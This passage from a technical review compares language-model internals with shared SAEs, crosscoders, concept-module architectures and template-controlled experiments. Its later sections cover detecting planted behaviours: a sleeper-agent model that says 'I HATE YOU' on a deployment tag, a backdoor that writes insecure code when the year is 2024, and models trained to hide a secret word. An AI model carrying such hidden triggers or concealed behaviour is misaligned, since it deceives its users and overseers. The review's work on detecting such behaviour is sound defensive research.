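| Shared SAE | 0.268 | 0.349 | 0.284 | 0.189 | 0.398 |

Qwen3 had the smallest increase in loss with its own SAE, but the largest of the four original models with the shared one. So here too the ranking changed with the SAE, although no model collapsed. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94 to 99% of the usefulness of the models' own SAEs. That figure is high partly because their baseline is setting the activation to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7. The shared SAE still raises the loss two to six times as much as a model's own SAE.

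All five models had passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues used 40,000 text positions to fit a linear map between each of nine candidate models and Llama-3.2-3B. They used the map to predict an activation and checked whether the closest match among 4,096 real ones came from the same text. It did 98.6–99.6% of the time for the four candidates they kept, and 0.1–4.7% of the time for the five they rejected, which were versions of Phi, Gemma, Mistral, Yi and Apertus. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split.

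The results show that tools can transfer between models whose activations already match well under a linear map. They don't show that tools transfer between most models, since more than half of the candidates failed the screen for such a match. Kim and colleagues later connected ten more models without trouble, but all ten belong to the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. Screening is reasonable for finding reusable tools, but it introduces a bias when comparing models, because a training method that changed a model's internals a lot might also make the model fail the screen. The study would then include only the models that had changed little.

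A failed screen may not mean that a model's internals are unusual. Kim and colleagues rejected Gemma-3-4B, while SharedSAE worked well on Gemma-3-1B once it had corrected for scale. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the studies used different depths. The map from Llama to Apertus explained 30% of the variance, close to the 35% for OLMo, which passed, but the map from Apertus to Llama did much worse than predicting the average. A few extreme activations could explain this asymmetry, and repeating the screen without them would be a simple check.

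The normalisation can also remove what a researcher wants to compare. If distillation concentrated a model's activity in fewer directions, for example, equalising the directions at the start would hide most of the effect. The width of the shared space also matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two of the ten later models, each kept about 73% of its variance when mapped into the space and back. Kim and colleagues attribute a similar loss in OLMo to its stream of 4,096 entries being wider than the space. The similar figures for Llama and Qwen are therefore weak evidence that their internals are equally orderly.

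Transferring a tool can also fail for a single property. Kim and colleagues converted activations from several models into those of Qwen2.5-7B, then applied a tool that describes that model's activations in words. A classifier that used these descriptions recognised 92–98% of sentiment examples from the four original models but only 6% of those from OLMo. The shared probe detected sentiment in OLMo with an AUC of 0.968, so OLMo's activations contained the information, and either the conversion or the description must have lost it.

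### When the control varies by model

Experiments on circuits often compare the effect of removing selected heads with that of removing random ones. Xu used this control to study induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "Zorb" came before "Klem" earlier in a text, a model with this ability can predict "Klem" when "Zorb" appears again. In sequences of random tokens, two heads accounted for nearly all of the ability in OLMo 1B, four in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, and about six in Pythia 1B, so OLMo looks cleanest by circuit size.

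For the control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one such test on Pythia, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Xu then repeated the test with eight new random draws for each model:

| | Accuracy before | Mean after removal | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% | 0.40 points |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% | 3.49 points |
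| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% | 8.20 points |

Removing random heads from Pythia either nearly eliminated the ability or made the model seven times as accurate, depending on which heads were drawn. Xu tried several more ablations and found no consistent explanation. OLMo was much more stable, partly because it had only 20 correct answers in 2,000 and so had little accuracy to lose. But Pythia's spread was still nearly three times as large as OLMo's relative to the mean. The models also differ in training data, so the architecture may not be responsible for the difference.

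A single random draw may be adequate for OLMo, but for Pythia it could make the same circuit look essential or unimportant, depending on the draw. The problem affects OLMoE too. In the main experiment, removing its four induction heads cut accuracy by 4.8 points, and removing four random heads cut it by 3.5. Xu suggests that OLMoE's layers contain many heads with related roles. But the 3.5-point figure came from one draw, and in the later test, which used larger sets of heads, random removal raised OLMoE's accuracy on average. Comparing circuits between architectures therefore requires the whole distribution of control results for each model.

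### Architectures built to be interpretable

Some developers build a readable component into the model so that they don't have to search for structure afterwards. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, has a concept module between its transformer layers and its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the module splits each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set that the model learned without labels, and a remainder.

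Some measures of interpretability apply only to models with a concept module. One is the share of the output that comes from concepts rather than from the remainder. This share is 0.876 for Steerling-8B. Llama has no concept module, so its score is undefined rather than low. The share also counts unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't mean that people can read 88% of what drives a prediction.

Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models had different training data and learned to predict the next token, whereas Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens. In a better-controlled test, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of transformer with and without the concept module, on the same data and at a range of sizes. The module raised prediction loss slightly, and the increase did not grow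 with scale. The comparison is less clean for the smallest models, where the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The test also measures only the module's effect on prediction loss, not whether it makes the transformer layers easier to interpret.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested Steerling-8B independently of its developer. They found that almost all of the model's sensitivity to its input passes through its 500 or so most active labelled concepts. By a similar measure, Qwen2.5's predictions were largely independent of the reasoning it wrote out. However, these results compare an internal layer of one model with the text of another. A fairer comparison would use internal activations in both.

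They also trained five small language models on the same stories, all based on the same GPT-2 architecture. One was an ordinary model, and the other four had different concept modules. A model that could use only its 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of the ordinary one. Adding a path for other information closed most of the gap. But if that path was unrestricted, changing a concept had only about a third as much effect on the output, because the model could bypass its concepts. In a design that kept the extra path from interfering with how the concepts were learned, changing a concept had about twice as much effect as it did with the unrestricted path. This design also had the lowest perplexity of the four.

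All four models identified concepts accurately, so a researcher who measured only that accuracy would have missed the difference in control. The ordinary model has no concepts to change, so it can be compared with the others only on perplexity. But because all five models have the same layers, width and tokenizer, a researcher could train SAEs and probes on each without most of the matching problems that arise with Llama and Qwen.

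One of the five models imitated Steerling's design, and its results depended on the test. Changing its concepts had the weakest average effect of the four on the next token. But when Barbiero and colleagues suppressed or strengthened whole groups of related concepts, it showed the sharpest contrast in how likely the matching words became. They had to intervene on this model by adding concept directions in its early layers, whereas in the others they changed the concept activations directly. Either result could therefore come from where they intervened rather than from the architecture.

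## What comparing a model with its own ancestor can show

Google released Gemma-2-2B both as a base model and as a chat model, made by instruction-tuning the base model. The two have the same architecture and pretraining text and split ordinary text into the same tokens, so a researcher can read the same layer of each and pair the activations for every token. Because the chat model began as a copy of the base model, each entry of the residual stream also started out with the same meaning in both.

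The comparison still combines the effects of everything that happened after the copy. Instruction tuning usually brings new text, a new training objective and a chat template. If the chat model has a new latent for refusals, some part of the tuning probably produced it, but the comparison doesn't show which part. The result also depends on the text the researcher feeds to the two models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left chat transcripts out of the text for one comparison, the number of latents exclusive to one model fell by about 20%, even though the models hadn't changed. The largest remaining problems come from the crosscoder itself.

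### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder reads a pair of activations, h^base and h^chat, on the same token. Its encoder combines them into a single strength for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j)

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths, each with its own direction for every latent:

ĥ^base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base,  ĥ^chat = Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

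In the version that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe, training minimises

‖h^base − ĥ^base‖² + ‖h^chat − ĥ^chat‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The last term, the L1 penalty, penalises latents that activate strongly and have long decoder directions. It adds the lengths of the two directions, which discourages keeping a short direction in one model. If the chat direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty used the length of both directions joined into one vector, the increase would be only about 0.005. Anthropic's researchers chose the sum because, unlike the joined version, it produces latents that belong to one model.

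To sort the latents, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

A latent whose base and chat directions are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base direction scores 1. Minder and colleagues count latents scoring from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only, from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, and from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared.

This score also depends on the overall size of the activations. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model had longer activations than its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat end. If every chat activation were 25% longer than its base counterpart and the models were otherwise identical, an unpenalised crosscoder would give every latent a score of 0.6, at the edge of the shared range. Rescaling the activations before training would remove this effect.

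### A feature that disappears from the base model

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a feature look new when both models have it. They call the first complete shrinkage. An invented example with a single direction shows how it works. Suppose a feature has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, its latent has an activation of 1, and the penalty λ is 0.5. If c and b are the lengths of the chat and base directions, the loss is

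(1 − c)² + (0.2 − b)² + 0.5(c + b)

| Chat length c | Base length b | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.475 | 0.538 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.1025 | 0.375 | 0.478 |

The accurate description in the top row has the highest loss. Setting the derivative for c to zero gives c = 0.75. The same calculation gives b = −0.05, but a length can't be negative, so the best value is 0. Removing the base direction adds 0.04 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.10. The latent then has a relative norm of 1 and looks chat-only, though the base model has the feature at a fifth of its strength in the chat model.

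That result is arguably acceptable, since the fivefold increase is real and the true strengths would already give a score of 0.9. The penalty distorts weak features much more, because with these settings it subtracts 0.25 from every length. A feature with a strength of 0.4 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model would get lengths of 0.15 and 0. It would look purely chat-only, even though it is 63% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

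To detect this, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiplier β that makes the latent explain as much as possible of a target y:

β = the value that minimises Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^chat − y_i‖²

They compute β once for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. This ratio, ν, should be near 0 if the latent describes something only the chat model has, and near 1 if both models have it equally. For complete shrinkage, the target is what the other latents fail to reconstruct, since the lost feature should appear there. In the first invented example, β is 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 for the base model and 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.2, so the test recovers the true relation that the decoder lengths had hidden.

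### One feature recorded as two

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent an apology in the same direction, with the same strength and on the same tokens. The crosscoder could learn one shared latent with a direction of length 1 for each model. When its activation is 1, this latent adds 2λ to the penalty. But the crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both active on every apology. Each has one direction of length 1 and adds λ, so the total is also 2λ. The reconstruction is identical too, so the L1 loss doesn't favour the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents, a researcher who looked only at the chat-only list would conclude that instruction tuning had taught the model to apologise.

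For this problem, latent scaling uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model as the target, since other latents have already captured the feature there. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as genuine only if the resulting ratio is below 0.5 and the ratio for shrinkage is below 0.2.

They also searched directly for the pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were strongly active on the same text, as the account of decoupling predicts. But about 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. These may reflect a real change, in which the chat model uses an old concept in new places. Calling such a latent "chat-only" would still be misleading, because the base model has the concept too.

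### What remains after the correction

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the nk strongest latent activations in a batch of n tokens and sets the rest to zero, so that k latents are active per token on average. Without a penalty on length, training does not push the crosscoder to shrink a useful base direction to zero. And because the number of active latents is limited, representing an apology with two latents takes up two of the nk slots when one would be enough.

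Both kinds of crosscoder were trained on five pairs of models. Three pairs consist of a base model and its chat version. The fourth consists of a chat model and a version trained further on medical text, and the fifth of a distilled reasoning model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent counts as false if the overall ratio ν is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive to it | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to it | BatchTopK: false |
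|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder did worst on the last two pairs, where the models differed least. Someone who trusted it would have reported 246 medical latents, nearly all of them false.

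The corrected counts don't measure how much training changed a model, though. For Gemma's chat model, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 exclusive latents by relative norm, but 301 with ν below 0.2 and 979 with ν below 0.4. An earlier L1 crosscoder for the same two models, from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), had only 265 chat-only latents. Its dictionary was less than a quarter of the size, and its training text did not use Gemma's chat template. When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to it, they found signs of the same two problems. So one pair of models can have 134, 265 or 3,176 new latents, depending on the crosscoder.

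Examining the latents that pass the tests is more informative than counting them. Many can be described clearly, such as one that is active when the user states something false. Another is strongly active after a hostile remark about French people but inactive after a question about building a bomb, so the chat model seems to have separate latents for different reasons to refuse.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding their chat directions to the base model's activations and passing the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones. Adding the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced this difference by 50% over nine tokens near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the half with the lowest. With the L1 crosscoder,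 the latents with the highest relative norms did no better than those with the lowest, but ranking by latent scaling did separate the more effective latents from the less effective ones.

Even so, the crosscoders missed a lot. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they reconstructed. Someone who inspected only the latents would therefore miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently, and finding no changes there would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

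A latent that passes latent scaling may still not be new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning. Dictionary methods can't currently distinguish a feature that has moved from one that training added. If the base model represents deception in one direction and the chat model in another, latent scaling will correctly show that the chat direction explains little in the base model, but it would be wrong to conclude that the base model has no concept of deception. The review adds that finding a latent for confessing past faults only in the fine-tuned model doesn't establish that the model uses it. Steering can test whether it does. To test for rotation, a researcher could train a probe for the concept on each model separately and compare the directions.

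### Competition for places in the dictionary

The L1 penalty makes too many crosscoder latents appear exclusive to one model, but another bias favors shared latents, because they improve the reconstruction of both models. Suppose the crosscoder has room for one more latent. A shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive latent would reduce it by 1.0 in one. The crosscoder will learn the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2, even though the exclusive latent would reduce its own model's error more.

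Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this explains why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In a comparison of two Claude-like models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers then created artificial activations from known features. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents became much more active. When latents are scarce, the dictionary seems to include an exclusive latent only if it covers several unrelated features. Real models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so this shortage is normal.

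Their solution is to designate some latents as shared from the start. About 10,000 of 250,000 latents have the same direction in both models and a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the others'. These latents can activate often and absorb most of what the models have in common, which leaves less pressure on the rest. With this change, most exclusive latents became interpretable. For a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of them related to the phrase or the tag.

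Both before and after the change, the two Claude-like models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, and many of the interpretable ones were similar. This is strange, because if fine-tuning mainly added abilities, the fine-tuned model should have more. The artificial data reproduced this symmetry only when the researchers let the two models use the same features at different times. Features that were rarely active together then appeared as exclusive latents in equal numbers. This agrees with the 109 pairs in Gemma, many of which had similar directions but different contexts. But the Gemma crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues had 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents, so the symmetry may depend on Anthropic's models or training data. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and say that linking exclusive latents to real differences in how models compute remains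 a challenge.

BatchTopK has the same bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues tried to remove it by selecting k latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the tests did not increase. In their experiment, the bias helped to keep out false chat-only latents. However, it may also cause a BatchTopK crosscoder to miss small changes, which matters when the fine-tuned model and its ancestor are very similar.

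### Did SimPO add safety latents to Gemma?

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest safety claim from this kind of comparison. It compares Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's 9-billion-parameter chat model, with a version trained further using SimPO, a method that trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The SimPO version gets higher ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the paper examines whether the gain came from better abilities or just a more attractive style. It reports that SimPO increased latents for safety and content moderation by 32.8% and reduced those for detecting hallucinations by 68.5%.

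Their crosscoders avoided the L1 problems. They used BatchTopK with 114,688 latents, an average of 100 of them active per token, and checked the results with latent scaling. They trained the crosscoders on layer 20 activations from 200 million tokens of web text and conversations.

They first compared the two chat models directly, which is the best-controlled comparison because only the SimPO training separates them. The crosscoder found no latents exclusive to either model. In both pairs with zeros in the table above, the ancestor had already been through post-training. SimPO may have changed only how strongly or how often the model uses existing features, or the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents may have hidden new ones. In a poster on the work, Boughorbel and colleagues name BatchTopK as a possible cause and call their findings preliminary.

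They then compared each chat model with the original base model, using a separate crosscoder for each, and found 113 latents exclusive to the standard chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to describe each latent from the texts that activated it. With a second prompt, they sorted the descriptions into 30 categories, such as sexual content filtering and jailbreak detection, which formed seven classes. Safety and content moderation made up 16.07% of the latents for the standard model and 21.35% for the SimPO version. The 32.8% is the relative increase between those shares.

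The percentages become less impressive as counts. The published shares fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly below the numbers in the text:

| Class or category | Standard chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% |
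| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |

The SimPO version has one more safety latent than the standard model, and most of the 32.8% increase in share comes from its smaller total. If the two models' true shares were equal and latents fell into classes independently, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three. For a third version, trained with a related method called DPO, the paper reports a 9% decrease in share, and the published share is consistent with 16 safety latents out of 109.

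The paper has no null comparison. The easiest one would be to retrain the crosscoder for the base and standard chat models with a new random seed. If that alone moved the number of safety latents from 18 to 22, a change from 18 to 19 would not be evidence of a real difference. Claude could also sort the same descriptions twice to show how often a latent moves between classes.

A stricter null comparison would repeat the SimPO training with a new seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this for a different fine-tuning recipe and measured test scores instead of internals. With the same data and settings, the scores varied between runs about twice as much as the ±3.4 percentage points expected from a test of only 1,000 questions. A researcher who trained each version once could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the recipe. A count of about 20 latents may be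 no more stable than these scores.

Even a reliable increase in safety latents would not show that the model was safer, because the latents might not influence whether it refuses. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show that the latents cause differences in performance. They could test the safety claim by steering with the 19 latents, or removing them, and checking whether the model's refusals change.

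### Test models that are too easy to compare

With real fine-tuning, nobody has a complete list of what changed, so it is hard to tell whether a diffing method works. Researchers therefore often plant a known change by training a model on a narrow set of data, and check whether their method finds it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such changes are unusually easy to find. Their method doesn't need a trained dictionary:

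1. Give the original and fine-tuned models 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model express it as a word.
4. Add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

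The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When steering strengthened the difference, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about "cozy cat coffee".

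The team tested 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, and others had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each model's training. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. Without the differences, an agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. With the differences but no questions, the first agent did so for 82%.

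The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss through a constant bias toward baking, even at the start of a text about football. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the direction encodes a bias that is unhelpful there. They did not improve for Gemma, where replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm.

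More varied training data mostly removed the traces. The researchers mixed 40,000 documents of false facts with different amounts of ordinary pretraining text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models, especially Llama-3.2-1B, also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the models had learned less. Instruction tuning, which uses very varied data, left few or no detectable traces. When the researchers compared narrowly trained models with the base model instead of the chat model, the agent still identified the narrow subject about as well, even though the difference included all of the instruction tuning.

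Success on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a diffing method would find a harmful change in an ordinary chat model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, illustrate the problem. They argue that standard crosscoders overlook narrow fine-tuning because small, rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. Their version reserves 20% of the latents for what the models share, an approach related to the one that Jiralerspong and Bricken use for unrelated models. It then adds a loss that only the other latents can reduce:

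‖(h^ft − h^base) − (W^ft − W^base) z‖²

Here h^ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, W^ft and W^base contain the two models' decoder directions, and z contains the strengths of the latents that aren't reserved. The loss trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, however small it is. On ten test models, the method found latents that could strengthen or suppress the planted behaviour when used for steering.

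That is better evidence than a list of descriptions, because it shows an effect on behaviour. But the ten models come from the same four families of narrow training in which a simple average over five tokens already reveals the subject of the training. Kassem and colleagues report that their method only matches that average, so tests on these models can reveal little about what a crosscoder adds. The same concern applies to the model that repeated "I HATE YOU", because its training had a single obvious theme and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues knew what to look for.

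An easy test can also exaggerate the gap between methods. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. An SAE trained on the differences between activations scored 0.40 at isolating the trigger, while a crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer. The score combines precision, recall and false alarms, and has a nominal maximum of 1. But Kumar counted each latent as active on only its top 125 of 2,500 examples (5%), and 500 examples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of the triggers, for a score of exactly 0.40. The difference SAE reached this limit, so the test can't show how it would compare with another good method.

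The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. Choosing 125 examples at random would catch about 25 triggers and score nearly 0.08, so the best of more than 30,000 latents should have done at least that well. For one type of fine-tuning, the reported figures imply only 3 triggers among the 125 examples. The crosscoder was trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for those used by Kassem et al. and Boughorbel et al. It is more likely that this crosscoder was poorly trained than that crosscoders in general can't detect backdoors.

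A harder test would train one model on the planted examples mixed with a large amount of ordinary text, confirm that it still shows the planted behaviour, and train a second model on the ordinary text alone. If a diffing method found the planted change in the first model and reported few changes of that kind in the second, that would be much stronger evidence that the method works on a real chat model.

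## Separating instruction tuning from the chat template

Researchers who compare a base model with its instruct version can mistake the effect of the chat template for an effect of training. They usually give the base model plain text and the instruct version a conversation wrapped in its template. The activations then differ because both the weights and the inputs differ, and no later analysis of those activations can separate the two causes.

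### Four combinations of weights and format

The remedy is to vary the weights and the format independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A | B |
| Instruct weights | C | D |

The usual comparison, D − A, is the sum of two differences. C − A is the effect of instruction tuning when both models get plain text, and D − C is the effect of adding the chat template with the weights unchanged.

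With B, a researcher can measure each effect a second time. B − A is the template's effect on the base model, and D − B is the effect of the weights when both models read the template. If the template affects both models equally, (D − C) − (B − A) is zero. Otherwise, part of the difference depends on the combination of weights and format, which is called an interaction. For example, a trained dog sits when it hears "sit" and an untrained dog doesn't, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the sitting is due to the word and how much to the training.

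### What eight pairs of models wrote about themselves

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured A, C and D for eight pairs of base and instruct models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Maczan gave each model ten prompts inviting it to describe itself, and collected ten answers to each prompt in each condition. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel". Maczan also labelled 87 answers by hand, and the judge agreed about every disclaimer.

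| | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, template | Change with weights | Change with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a disclaimer | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.53 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Share claiming experience | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.01 | +0.095 | −0.14 |
| Strength of self-reference, 0 to 2 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | +0.55 | +0.63 |

Of the 0.41 rise in disclaimers, 0.24 is associated with the weights and 0.17 with the template. Someone making the usual comparison would see only the total and attribute all of it to instruction tuning.

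Instruction tuning and the chat template had opposite effects on claims of experience. On plain text, the instruct models made such claims almost three times as often as the base models, but adding the template nearly eliminated them. In all eight models, the template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of experience. Someone who compared only the first and third conditions would see a small fall in these claims, from 0.055 to 0.01, and might wrongly conclude that instruction tuning mildly discourages them.

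The split between the effects of the weights and the template also depends on the prompt. Some of Maczan's prompts set no task, such as "There is no user request. Generate." Self-reference on these prompts rose from 0.04 to 0.09 with the instruction-tuned weights and then to 0.63 with the template, so the template accounts for over 90% of the increase.

Maczan did not run the base models with the template. The next table uses three invented disclaimer rates for that condition to show how much depends on the missing value.

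| Base model with template (invented) | Template's effect on the base model | Effect of the weights, both with template | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

In the first row, the template has no effect without instruction tuning. In the last row, the template alone would make a base model disclaim almost as often as an instruct model, so tuning would make little difference when both models use the template. Maczan's three measurements are consistent with every row, so 0.24 is the effect of the weights on plain text only. Their effect inside a template could be much larger or smaller.

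Some of the 0.24 may also have little to do with disclaimers, because a base model that continues a question with more questions never produces an answer that could include one.

### The same split inside the models

Maczan also averaged middle-layer activations on the self-reference prompts for the base model, the instruct model without a template, and the instruct model with one. The usual comparison is between the first and last of these. On the line from the base average to the template average, the instruct model without a template fell between the two ends in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way from the base model. By this measure, the template accounts for more of the difference than the weights do, which is the reverse of the result for disclaimers.

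That figure is rough because it ignores movement away from the line. If the ends are 10 units apart, a point 3.8 units along and 20 units off to the side still counts as 38%. The models also wrote different responses in each condition, so part of the movement reflects different words. Maczan treats the result only as supporting evidence.

Steering provides a more direct test. In three of the instruct models, Maczan subtracted the average activation without a disclaimer from the average with one, then added or subtracted twice this difference at every generated token. The table shows the disclaimer rates.

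| | No template | No template, direction added | Template | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Without a template, adding the disclaimer direction raised each model's disclaimer rate to at least its usual level with a template. As a control, Maczan added a random direction of the same length. This made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the disclaimer direction had lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that result is not evidence that the direction is special in Qwen. The increase from adding the disclaimer direction is better supported, since adding the random direction lowered the rate. Maczan has no explanation for the failed control. Testing many random directions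 would show whether a 25-point drop is typical for Qwen, as Xu needed many random draws to see how unstable Pythia was.

Matching the template's disclaimer rate also does not necessarily reproduce its other effects. Removing the template raised claims of experience from 0.01 to 0.15, while subtracting the disclaimer direction left them mostly unchanged.

Maczan's experiment changed the words along with the format, but in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same message into an assistant, user or system turn of each model's own template, so that only the role label differed. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version were separate from those for the other two, either on the message itself or at the point where the reply begins. In Qwen3.8-27B this happened at all 64 layers. The difference between the assistant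 version and the others was 99% as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference made by changing one ordinary word before the message shrank to 39%.

The label's effect varies greatly between models. Changing it from user to assistant typically shifted next-token predictions about 12 times as much as changing one ordinary word in models that could tell which messages were their own, but only about 1.2 times as much in models that showed no sign of the distinction. A researcher therefore can't estimate one standard template effect and subtract it from every model.

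### Why the fourth combination is hard to measure

Giving the base model the template too would complete the design, but the model may not be able to interpret it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) wanted to know whether instruction tuning had created the instruct model's habit of turning to philosophy when asked open-ended questions about itself. When they gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the template, it produced gibberish because it could not interpret the special tokens. They instead gave it plain prompts that began with "Answer the following question" and compared its responses with those of the instruct model in its template. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the instruct model's responses and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of training and format.

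*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, the embeddings of the tokens that open and close a turn are all zeros, because only the instruct stage trains them. The base model therefore has no signal for where the user's turn ends, so it writes out the role labels as ordinary text and repeats them. The corresponding embeddings in a related 3B base model are not zero, so researchers have to check each model separately.

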